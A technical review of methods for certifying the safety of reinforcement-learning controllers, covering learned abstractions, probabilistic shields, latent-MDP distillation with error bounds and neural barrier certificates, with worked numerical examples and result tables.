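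The researchers tested CASTLE on four standard control tasks, using 2,500 recorded runs of a trained deep-learning agent for each. Two of the tasks are Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its tip up to a certain height, and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. The results are averages over five experiments.

| Task | Variables | Features | Clusters | Model states | Average reward | Goal reached |
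|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | chosen by a person | 256 | 472 | −113 | 42% within 100 steps, 82% within 130 |
| Acrobot | 6 | LDA | 256 | 482 | −156 | 4% within 100 steps, 35% within 130 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | chosen by a person | 512 | 1,122 | 213 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | LDA | 512 | 1,100 | 103 | 35% |
| Mountain car | 2 | all variables | 256 | 363 | −136 | 42% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | all variables | 128 | 213 | 195 | 88% |

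The 42% for the mountain car must refer to a stricter limit than 200 steps. The car loses a point per step, so if 58% of the runs had lasted all 200 steps, the others would have had to finish in 48 steps on average, whereas the deep-learning agent needed about 110.

On Lunar Lander, the policy based on hand-picked features earned more reward than two of three deep-learning agents and came close to the third. On the mountain car, CASTLE did somewhat worse than the deep-learning agent that supplied its recordings. Tappler and colleagues point out that their policies maximise the chance of success and ignore the reward. They also report that CASTLE used about 490,000 steps on the mountain car, compared with a million for training the deep-learning agent. But CASTLE also depended on those million steps, because it used that agent's recordings.

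The gap between hand-picked features and LDA shows how much a person still contributes. The user also chooses the number of clusters. More clusters gave better policies on the mountain car and the cart-pole, but the model took longer to learn.

### Safe and unsafe states in one cluster

The label "bad", like the unsafe label on Ji and Filieri's boxes, marks only failures that have already happened, not the boundary of the safe region. The k-means algorithm is given no information about where that boundary lies either.

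The braking car from the earlier examples can stop in time from 9 m/s if it is more than 20 metres from the wall. Suppose a cluster contains all states at this speed between 17 and 25 metres from the wall. In the recordings, the car entered the cluster 100 times and braked each time. In 90 cases it was more than 20 metres away and stopped in time, and in the other 10 it was closer and crashed. The learned model therefore gives the cluster a crash probability of 10%.

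The 10% risk describes how often the recorded agent braked too late. No single state in the cluster has that risk, since the car always crashes from 19 metres and never from 22 metres. A policy computed from the model may coast for longer and enter the cluster mostly at 18 or 19 metres. Its real risk is then close to 100%, although the model still predicts 10%. A sound abstraction would treat the whole cluster as unsafe.

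The active phase can correct such an error, but only after the new policy has crashed. Automata learning can also help if the late arrivals come through a different sequence of clusters. Dimensionality reduction can make the problem worse, because LDA looks for features that separate the agent's actions. If the agent brakes at both 19 and 22 metres, LDA may discard the difference between them.

Tappler and colleagues give no bound on the difference between the model and the real environment, so a probability computed by PRISM is exact for the model but only an estimate for the system. This is a common weakness of methods that fit a model and then analyse it. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey of several hundred articles, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note that the mismatch remains difficult to quantify. Tappler and colleagues visually inspected the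 Lunar Lander policies and found that failed runs ended with the craft hovering near the landing site instead of crashing. They leave the use of their models for shields to future work.

### How accurate a count is

The statistical part of the error is easier to bound. Suppose an action led to failure in a share p̂ of n independent trials, and the true probability is p. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ,

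|p̂ − p| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

At 99% confidence, the error is at most about 0.05 after 1,000 visits to a cell. After 250 visits the bound is about 0.10, because it doubles when the data is cut to a quarter.

A model has many probabilities, and a proof is valid only if all their bounds hold at once. If each of 1,000 bounds may fail with a probability of 1%, some of them probably will. The usual remedy is to divide a total failure probability of 1% equally among the bounds. With 1,000 visits for each bound, the error then grows from 0.05 to 0.08. The error grows slowly with the number of bounds because the required confidence enters the formula only through a logarithm.

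The inequality bounds the average over the visited states of a cell. In the car example, more recordings of the same agent would make the 10% estimate more precise, but they would not show that failure is unavoidable from some of the states.

### Shields with a margin for error

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixed cells by starting from a finite MDP or a supplied finite grouping of states, so only the transition probabilities are unknown. The method estimates them by sampling every action in every state with a simulator, computes an interval for each probability, and builds a shield that is safe for all values within the intervals.

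The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the exact distribution of the counts and are usually narrower than Hoeffding intervals. Suppose the total risk of failure may not exceed 10%. An action leads to a dangerous state in 15 of 100 samples, and from there even the best policy fails 60% of the time. A shield that uses the 15% estimate calculates a risk of 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% and permits the action. If the true probability of reaching the dangerous state is 20%, the real risk is 12%. A robust shield that uses the interval's upper bound of 25% calculates a worst-case risk of 15%, so it can permit the action at most two-thirds of the time, provided that the agent takes a risk-free action otherwise.

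The shield tracks the remaining risk as a budget. It allows an action, or a random mixture of actions, if the expected budget needed afterwards does not exceed the current one, even in the worst case. Each next state must receive a budget at least as large as an upper bound on its unavoidable risk, so the agent always has a permitted action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy that follows the shield meets the safety requirement. They also prove that, with enough samples and under some further conditions, the shield becomes nearly as permissive as one based on the true MDP. Both theorems concern the probability of failure, so a run that the shield permits can still fail.

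Sampling alone cannot show that a transition is impossible, because an unobserved transition may just be rare. The method therefore assumes that either the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each is known. With a minimum of 5%, for example, the method can rule out an unobserved transition once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to more than 95%. If all samples lead to the same next state, this takes 104 samples at 99% confidence.

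The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields based on point estimates often missed the safety target with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields met it, but earned less reward with little data. For the slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were at first too wide for any robust shield to exist. The evidence for safety is mainly the proof, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and even 15 safe episodes can rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 99% confidence.

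### Learning the probabilities while acting

A simulator can start from any state, but a real machine has to reach a state before anyone can collect data there. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's own experience and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. They again take the finite set of states and the possible transitions as given.

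By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%, even in the worst case the intervals allow. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those within one percentage point of the safest. At the start, the intervals are so wide that usually no action qualifies.

A cautious shield blocks unexplored actions as well as those known to be dangerous, so it can prevent the learning that would make it less cautious. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose any action at random, which means the shield doesn't guarantee safety during training. In two of the five test environments, agents that always had to follow the shield failed to discover better routes.

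The intervals also differ in their guarantees. The researchers tested Hoeffding intervals, which have a guarantee for finite data, but these sometimes remained too wide to be useful. The default method, LUI, starts with a prior interval for each probability and updates it with the observed frequencies. It needs less data, and its intervals eventually converge to the true probabilities, but they have no guarantee for finite data.

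The test environments had 202 to 2,000 states, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. In "gravity", an agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. The table compares three versions of the final policy.

| Shield in the gravity environment | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| adaptive, with default settings | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| based on the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

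The adaptive shield prevented most failures, but the agent earned less reward than it would have with the true probabilities. In an environment where the agent must avoid another aircraft, the adaptive shield's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, despite the 5% threshold. The threshold limits only the risk from the current state onwards and doesn't count the risk the agent has already taken. The exception for states without a sufficiently safe action can add further risk.

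The 100-step horizon also affects safety. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other risky but more rewarding. Shields with a horizon of 75 steps or fewer let it take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes failed. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and never failed.

### From one sample to every state in a cell

For a continuous system, a bound must hold for every state in a cell, not just for the cell's average. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) extend each sample to the whole cell by assuming a known Lipschitz constant. The constant limits how far apart two states can be after one step, relative to their starting distance, under the same action and the same random disturbance. With a constant of 0.5, states that start 1 metre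 apart are at most 0.5 metres apart after one step.

The one-dimensional system x′ = x/2 + 1.2 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. Suppose an algorithm is given this constant but not the formula, and has observed a step from 1.5 to 1.95. Every state in the cell [1, 2) is within 0.5 of 1.5, so its successor is within 0.25 of 1.95, between 1.7 and 2.2. This interval overlaps both [1, 2) and [2, 3). The true successors also range from 1.7 to 2.2, so the estimate is exact. If the observed step had started at 1.1, the interval would be wider, from 1.3 to 2.2.

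With random disturbances, every sample gives a different box. The algorithm counts the boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell and all boxes that touch it. After a Clopper–Pearson correction for the limited number of samples, the first count gives a lower bound on the transition probability and the second gives an upper bound. The resulting interval MDP covers every state in each cell with the chosen confidence. A mixed cell no longer produces a misleading average, but its intervals may be very wide.

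The test problem was a car that has to reach a goal in a maze, with 200 million samples and a supplied grid of 12 × 12 cells. To get smaller boxes, the researchers divided each cell into smaller pieces called voxels, computed intervals for each voxel and combined them so that they cover the whole cell. With 121 possible control inputs, the samples were distributed as follows:

| Voxels per cell | Samples per voxel and input | Result |
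|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11,500 | bounds too weak to be useful |
| 4 | about 2,900 | useful bounds |
| 9 | about 1,300 | useful bounds |

The undivided cells had by far the most data, but their boxes were too large for the extra samples to help.

### Cell size against sample size

Dividing a fixed number of samples among more cells makes each cell's estimate less accurate, so smaller cells are not always better. Suppose 1,000 visits are spread evenly over a square region, and the probability that an action fails rises steadily from 0.1 at the left edge to 0.5 at the right. A cell's estimate can be wrong for a particular state because the state's failure probability differs from the cell's average, and because the average itself is uncertain. The table gives the largest error from each cause, with the second bounded by Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence for each cell.

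| Grid | Visits per cell | Difference from the average | Statistical error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 × 2 | 250 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 × 3 | about 111 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 4 × 4 | about 63 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 8 × 8 | about 16 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The best grid here has four cells, and a 4 × 4 grid is slightly worse than no division. Splitting a cell can shrink the computed safe region when the transitions are estimated from a fixed amount of data, but not when they are exact.

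The best cell size shrinks slowly as the amount of data grows. In two dimensions, halving both the discretisation error and the sampling error takes four times as many cells and four times as many visits to each, or 16 times the data. In six dimensions, it takes 256 times the data. The best size also varies across the state space. Large cells are sufficient where all states behave alike, and small ones are worth the extra data near the boundary of the safe region, but an algorithm would first have to locate that boundary.

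### Estimating each coordinate separately

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen et al., 2026) uses samples more efficiently by estimating fewer probabilities. The earlier method estimates the probability of moving to each target cell. A grid with 30 intervals in each of four dimensions has 810,000 target cells for every starting cell and action. The factored method estimates a separate distribution for each coordinate, about 120 values in total, and multiplies the four corresponding values to get the probability of a target cell.

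With fewer estimates, each can use a less strict confidence level. In this example, a given accuracy requires about 27% fewer samples. The algorithm also checks each axis separately, so a box no longer has to fit inside a target cell along every axis at once.

Multiplying the coordinates' probabilities is valid only if their disturbances are independent given the state and action. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a drone either left and down or right and up, each with a probability of 50%. Left and down each have an estimated probability of 50%, so multiplying them gives 25% for the lower left corner. If there is an obstacle in that corner, the model's estimate of the risk is half the true value. The car in the 2025 maze violates the independence assumption because random errors in its speed and steering affect both coordinates at once.

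The table compares the earlier "flat" method with the factored one on the same supplied grids. The percentages are certified lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal and hold with an overall confidence of at least 95%. In the unicycle problem, a vehicle must also avoid an obstacle.

| System | Cells | Memory, flat and factored | Bound with 1,000 samples per cell and action | Bound with 25,000 samples |
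|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2,601 | 32 → 11 MB | 90.1% → 91.8% | 99.6% → 99.7% |
| Pendulum | 40,000 | 162 → 35 MB | 35.0% → 49.4% | 89.3% → 90.8% |
| Mountain car | 250,000 | 369 → 140 MB | 7.4% → 9.4% | 88.8% → 90.2% |
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 6,197 → 401 MB | 0.1% → 26.8% | 86.1% → 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 810,000 | 80,202 → 3,393 MB | out of memory → 50.2% | out of memory → 86.8% |

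The abstract reports improvements of up to 25 percentage points and up to 23 times less memory. The largest gain in the bounds is almost 27 points, for the unicycle with the fewest samples, and it shrinks to about 6 points with the most. For the other three systems that the flat method could handle, the gain with 25,000 samples is less than 2 points. The factored method therefore helps most when data are scarce or the system is too large for the flat method.

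"Scarce" is relative, since even 1,000 samples for each cell and action of the mountain car add up to 750 million samples. The certified bound of 90.2% took almost 19 billion samples. CASTLE found a working policy for a similar car in about 490,000 steps, but without a certificate.

In all five benchmarks, the system must reach a goal. Staying safe forever is harder to certify from samples alone. As in robust shielding, a transition that never occurred in the data may still be possible, so the upper bound on its probability stays above zero. Nazeri and colleagues note that this makes some properties trivial. If every step might lead to an unsafe cell with even a tiny probability, then in the worst case the system is certain to fail eventually, whatever the controller does. Certifying a safe region in the strict sense therefore requires additional knowledge about which transitions are impossible.

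The 2026 shields and the factored abstractions take the partition as given and learn only the probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues suggest adapting the partition during data collection to reduce the number of samples. Such a method would have to choose the cells and bound their probabilities from the same limited data.

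## A finite code learned by a neural network

A neural network can choose the cells and learn the transitions between them at the same time. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train an encoder that turns each continuous state into a short string of bits. All states with the same string form a cell. They also train an MDP over these strings and a simplified policy that takes only the string as input. They derive a bound on the difference between the model and the real environment, and estimate it from samples. CASTLE's clusters also came from recorded runs, but without such a bound.

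### Compressing a state into bits

The method needs no equations of motion. It starts with a policy that deep reinforcement learning has already trained and an environment in which this policy can run. From the recorded steps, it trains four components together:

- The encoder φ turns a state s into a code φ(s).
- The latent MDP predicts the reward and the probabilities of the next code from the current code and action. "Latent" is the usual word for internal quantities that a network learns.
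- The latent policy picks an action from the code alone and learns to imitate the original policy. Researchers call this distillation.
- The decoder tries to reconstruct the original state from the code.

For CartPole, the codes have nine bits, so the latent MDP has 2⁹ = 512 states, few enough for a model checker to handle. If the actions are continuous as well, the method also learns a small set of discrete actions and translates each one back into a continuous action.

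An encoder and a decoder trained together form an autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a probability for each bit instead of a fixed value, and training minimises the sum of the distortion and the rate. The distortion is high if the decoder reconstructs states poorly or the model predicts the wrong actions and rewards. The rate is high if the code of the real next state differs from the latent MDP's prediction.

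The two terms conflict. Detailed codes lower the distortion but are hard to predict. If every state has the same code, prediction is trivial, but the code is useless. Training often leads to this second outcome, known as posterior collapse. In one CartPole test, the encoder ended up using only two codes. To prevent this, Delgrange and colleagues start the rate's weight at zero and increase it gradually. They also reward the encoder for using many codes, and they replay transitions more often if their codes are rare or the model handles them badly.

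### How gradients pass through a bit

Networks learn by gradient descent, which relies on how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A slight change almost never flips a bit, so a bit gives no such information. During training, the method therefore replaces each bit with a number between 0 and 1, a technique called continuous relaxation:

b = σ((α + x)/λ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here α is the network's output for this bit, x is random noise and λ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose α + x is 0.6. At a temperature of 2/3, b is 0.71, and a small increase in α raises b noticeably. At a temperature of 0.1, b is 0.998, which is almost a binary value. Training starts with a temperature of 2/3 for the encoder and lowers it towards zero. The deployed policy and the model checker use only zeros and ones.

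### Why the code must keep the safety labels

Some bits of the code are labels defined by a person, such as "the pole is at a safe angle", and the encoder copies their values into the code. In CartPole, two of the nine bits are labels, and the network computes the other seven. Because the labels are part of the code, a safe state and an unsafe state can never share the same code. If they could, the code would count as a failure for some of its states but not for others, and the model checker could not give a correct answer.

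Like CASTLE's "bad" label, these labels describe only the present moment, so a state where the braking car can still stop may have the same code as one where it cannot.

### Two losses and the bound they give

Two losses measure how well the latent MDP matches the original environment:

L_R = the average of |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|,

L_P = the average of D(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

In the reward loss L_R, R is the real reward for action a in state s, and R̄ is the latent MDP's prediction. In the transition loss L_P, φP(· | s, a) is the real distribution of the next code, which is obtained by taking a in s and encoding the next state. P̄ is the predicted distribution. D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of codes. For example, if the next code is A with probability 0.9 in reality and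 0.8 in the model, and B otherwise, then D is 0.1.

Both averages weight each state and action by how often they occur in the long run when the latent policy controls the original environment. The theory assumes that these long-run frequencies don't depend on the starting state, which holds for tasks that restart after every episode.

Now let Q(s, a) be the discounted probability of failure after taking action a in state s and then following the latent policy. "Discounted" means that a failure after t steps counts only γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Let Q̄(φ(s), a) be the same quantity in the latent MDP, where a model checker can compute it. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

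the average of |Q(s, a) − Q̄(φ(s), a)| ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

The proof splits the error after one step into two parts. Let E be the average error on the left-hand side of the bound. The model may predict the wrong distribution of next codes, which adds at most L_P, and its value for the next state may also be wrong. In the long run, next states occur with the same frequencies as current states, so this second error is also at most E on average. Discounting by one step gives E ≤ γ(L_P + E), and solving for E gives the bound. States that have already failed add no error, because the labels ensure that both values are 1.

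For expected reward, the corresponding bound is (L_R + γKL_P) / (1 − γ), where K is the smaller of R*/(1 − γ) and K_R/(1 − γK_P). R* is the largest absolute reward in the latent MDP under the latent policy, and K_R and K_P limit how much the expected rewards and the next-code distributions can differ between two codes. The rewards must be scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Estimating the losses from a run

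Measuring L_P directly would require returning to the same state many times to find the real distribution of next codes. Delgrange and colleagues instead compare each prediction with the one code that follows. If the model gave this code a probability of p, the loss for that step is 1 − p. The average loss over many steps estimates an upper bound on L_P.

Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of steps. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, both estimates are within ε of the quantities they estimate after

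T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps, regardless of the number of variables or codes. Like Ji and Filieri's convergence result, the proof treats successive steps as independent draws.

A tiny example with four steps shows the whole calculation. Suppose the model gave the codes that followed probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 1 and 0.99. The losses are 0.01, 0.02, 0 and 0.01, with an average of 0.01. If we ignore the sampling error and set γ to 0.9, the bound on the failure probability is

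0.9 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.09.

If the latent MDP has an average discounted failure probability of 5%, the real average is at most 14%. For the reward, suppose L_R is 0.02 and R* is 0.5. Then K is at most 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the average error in value is at most (0.02 + 0.9 × 5 × 0.01)/0.1 = 0.65, on a scale from −5 to 5.

The estimate can be much higher than the true loss. If the next code is A or B with 50% probability each and the model predicts exactly this, L_P is zero, but the estimate counts every step as a loss of 0.5. Grouping states into cells causes such randomness even in deterministic systems. A slowly moving car sometimes stays in its cell for another step and sometimes leaves it, depending on its exact position, which the code does not record.

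### The experiments of 2021

The first experiments covered five standard control tasks, with codes of 9 bits for CartPole, 10 for the mountain car, 13 for Acrobot and the pendulum, and 16 for Lunar Lander. The researchers trained five models per task. The reward loss stayed low, while the transition loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models. The researchers also ran each latent policy in the original environment for 30 episodes, and the latent policies eventually earned about as much reward as the original ones.

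The guarantee applies only to the latent policy, so an engineer who wants to rely on the verification has to deploy that policy instead of the original one. Like Trainify's controllers, the latent policy cannot react to differences between states in the same cell.

The 2021 method also wrongly treated the bits of the next code as independent when predicting them. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, give an example with three-bit codes, where the first bit means "goal" and the second "unsafe". The best prediction with independent bits sets the three bits to 1 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4.

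| Next code | Meaning | True probability | With independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | goal | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 010 | unsafe | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 011 | unsafe | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 000 | neither | 0 | 3/16 |
| the other four | never occur | 0 | 6/16 |

The model assigns the right probability to each bit but the wrong probabilities to combinations of bits. It even gives a probability of 1/4 to codes that are both "goal" and "unsafe". In 2021, the researchers worked around this by simulating another 200,000 steps after training and counting the transitions between codes.

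### What the Wasserstein version changed

The 2023 version, WAE-MDP, predicts the bits one after another, each depending on the earlier ones, so it can represent the true probabilities in the table. Its training objective also includes L_R and L_P, which the variational autoencoder reduces only indirectly.

The objective uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance. To compute it, the method trains extra networks to make their outputs differ as much as possible between the two distributions while keeping their slopes at or below 1.

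The training data come from the original policy, but the bound applies to the latent policy. A further term in the objective therefore compares transitions under the original policy with those that the latent MDP produces under the latent policy. The more similar these transitions are, the more informative the measured losses are about the policy that will be deployed.

The new version avoids posterior collapse, so it needs neither the gradual weighting nor the special replay of transitions. Delgrange and colleagues report that it distils policies up to ten times faster and that, when the policies perform equally well, its losses are similar to or lower than those of the earlier version. The latent policies recovered the original performance and sometimes exceeded it. Policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, still took a lot of work to distil.

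For each task, the table shows the model that best balances reward and losses, with γ = 0.99. The fifth column is calculated from the transition loss. The last column is the discounted probability of failure in the latent MDP. Failure in CartPole means an unsafe position or angle. In the other tasks, it means that an episode ends without reaching the goal, landing safely or staying in the safe region.

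| Task | Codes | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on the error in failure probability | Gap in expected reward | Failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 37.8 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

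### What the measured losses prove

None of these bounds restricts the real failure probability, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 and the smallest bound in the table is 13. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so the transition loss would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to fall below 1. The sampling error is multiplied by the same factor, so a tolerance of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the failure probability. Reducing this to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps instead of 33,400.

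In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues wrote that losses between 0.2 and 0.6 bound the average difference in value. For failure probabilities, this is true only if γ is at most 0.5, because the factor exceeds 1 otherwise. A smaller γ tightens the bound by giving less weight to later failures. With γ = 0.5, the bound for Lunar Lander drops to 0.13, but a failure ten steps ahead has a weight of less than 0.001.

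The models may still be much better than the bounds suggest, since the estimate counts harmless randomness as a loss. One sign of this is the gap in expected reward between the latent MDP's value at the start and the average of real runs. If the rewards are scaled as the theory requires, values can range from −50 to 50, so even the largest gap, 4.33, is fairly small. But this gap only measures the difference in average reward from the start, so it is weak evidence about rare failures.

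Discounting also makes the failure values smaller than the probability of failure. A failure at step 200 counts for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If all the pendulum's failures occurred at that step, a value of 0.035 would mean that about 26% of episodes fail.

### A rare state costs the encoder little

Even a small transition loss would leave a second problem, because the bound is an average over the states that the policy visits. Suppose that the braking car is in a state from which it can no longer stop at only one in 10,000 steps, and that the encoder gives such states the same code as states from which the car can stop. The loss at a single step is at most 1, so these states add at most 0.0001 to L_P, even if the model's predictions from them are completely wrong. With γ = 0.9, they raise the bound by at most 0.0009. Giving them a separate code would therefore barely lower the loss, and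 it would use up one of a limited number of codes.

Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If s₁ and s₂ share a code, their discounted failure probabilities V satisfy

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ (γL_P / (1 − γ)) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time that the system spends in s. The bound is weak exactly where it would be most useful. With an average error of only 0.0009, a state that takes up one step in 10,000 already makes the right-hand side larger than 9. In a continuous space, a single state usually has a share of zero, so the formula says nothing about it.

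The same division affects the start of an episode, where a verifier usually wants to know the failure probability. In the four-step example, the average error was at most 0.09. If the system spends 5% of its time in the starting state, the bound on the error there is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The average gives little weight to states that the policy almost never reaches, but these states also contribute little to the overall risk. Delgrange and colleagues chose these averages because they cover the states that the policy being verified is likely to reach. They suit a requirement that limits the failure rate, but not one that forbids failure. If, once in 10,000 steps, the car enters a state from which it cannot avoid crashing, and an episode lasts 200 steps, it crashes in about 2% of episodes.

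### Covering more states, and updating the certificate

The 2021 work proposes two ways to expose the encoder to more of the state space. The first trains the original policy from random starting states, so that it behaves sensibly in states it would otherwise rarely reach. The second lets the latent policy choose some actions during data collection, which adds states reached only through the latent policy's mistakes. In the Acrobot and pendulum experiments, the latent policy initially chose half the actions, and its share then fell towards zero. Both methods can improve the codes of unusual states, but the bound still averages over the states that the final policy visits.

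In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes current estimates of the abstraction error as conservative and often static, because they assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the agent has already explored the whole space. His example is a delivery robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a promising shortcut. The robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it, so the model predicts that the shortcut is safe.

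Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for different parts of the environment and updating the estimates as the robot collects data. The verifier could then mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would plan fewer steps ahead where the model is unreliable. He also suggests building on safe policy improvement, a family of methods that keep all models that are consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it is better under all of them. These methods need a lot of data and do not yet scale to general state spaces.

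The proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested. Local estimates would show errors that are not visible in the average, but each needs its own data. By the 2021 formula, estimating the transition loss on the shortcut to within 0.01 would take about 33,400 steps there. Before the verifier could certify the route, the robot would have to take those steps among the real forklifts or in a simulator that reproduces their behavior.

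## A safe region learned as a function

The error bound for a learned code is an average, so it is weakest for the rare states in which a system fails. A barrier certificate can cover every state. It is a function B of the state that is negative inside a region the system cannot leave and positive in the unsafe states. The region's boundary is the zero level of B, the set of states where B is zero. A neural network can learn such a function without anyone first dividing the state space into cells.

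### Three conditions on a function

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use the standard definition for a system that moves continuously according to dx/dt = f(x). The system is safe if a differentiable function B satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
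- Wherever B(x) = 0, the value of B falls as the system moves: ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0.

The gradient ∇B lists the slope of B along each dimension. Its dot product with f, called the Lie derivative, is the rate at which B changes along a run.

To reach an unsafe state, a run would have to go from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. Since B changes continuously along the run, B would have to pass through zero without decreasing, which the third condition rules out. This argument applies to runs of any length.

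A continuous version of the earlier one-dimensional system is dx/dt = 2.4 − x. Suppose that x ranges from 0 to 4, that states from 3 upward are unsafe, and that the system starts between 0 and 2. The function B(x) = x − 2.8 is a barrier certificate:

- In the unsafe states, B is at least 0.2.
- In the initial states, B is at most −0.8.
- The only zero is at x = 2.8, where B changes at a rate of 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4.

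Although the system is safe and the candidate x − 2.2 also has the right signs, the candidate fails the third condition because the system is still moving upward at 2.2.

A system that moves in separate steps could jump over the boundary without landing on it. The third condition must then cover the whole region, requiring B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. With x′ = x/2 + 1.2, every x up to 2.8 leads to an x′ of at most 2.6, so B(x) = x − 2.8 works here too.

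### Some action instead of a fixed policy

A barrier certificate concerns one fixed policy, which is part of f. A control barrier function instead describes a region in which some available action always keeps the system safe. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, reverse the signs, so that B ≥ 0 inside the region. In each such state, at least one action must satisfy

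dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, B must not fall. Further inside it may fall, but only at a limited rate.

For the car that brakes at 2 m/s², one suitable function is B = d − v²/3, where d is the distance from the wall and v is the speed. Braking changes B at a rate of −v + 4v/3 = v/3, which is never negative, so the condition holds throughout the region. At 9 m/s, the region begins 27 metres from the wall, although the car needs only about 20 metres to stop. Coasting lowers B at a rate of v, so with α(B) = B, a shield built on this function would permit coasting at 9 m/s only when the car is at least 36 metres from the wall.

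### Counterexamples as training data

Engineers can find such functions by hand only for simple systems. For harder ones, researchers commonly use a loop of two programs, a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner trains a network on sampled states. The loss is positive wherever a sample breaks one of the conditions.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state that breaks a condition.
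3. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.
4. Otherwise, the learner adds the state to its samples and trains again.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the learner can choose only c in B(x) = x − c. Its samples are 0, 1 and 2 from the initial states and 3, 3.5 and 4 from the unsafe states. The choice c = 2.2 separates them, but the verifier returns the state 2.2 as a counterexample. If the learner moves c to 2.8, the next check succeeds, but if it moves c only to 2.3, it gets another counterexample. Each counterexample changes the function, rather than splitting a cell as it would in counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

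Poor samples can slow the loop down but cannot make an accepted certificate wrong, because the verifier checks all states. This check therefore takes the most computation. FOSSIL, a widely used tool, does it with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution.

### Cells inside the verifier

A verifier can also divide the state space itself and bound the function on each part. For B(x) = x − 2.8, it could proceed as follows:

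| Cell | Range of B | Rate of change of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | −2.8 to −0.8 | not needed | contains no zero |
| [2, 4] | −0.8 to 1.2 | −1.6 to 0.4 | undecided, split |
| [3, 4] | 0.2 to 1.2 | not needed | contains no zero |
| [2, 3] | −0.8 to 0.2 | −0.6 to 0.4 | undecided, split |
| [2, 2.5] | −0.8 to −0.3 | not needed | contains no zero |
| [2.5, 3] | −0.3 to 0.2 | −0.6 to −0.1 | proved |

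The verifier does not need transitions between these cells, and the cells' edges do not have to match the boundary of the safe region. It splits a cell only where its bounds are too loose.

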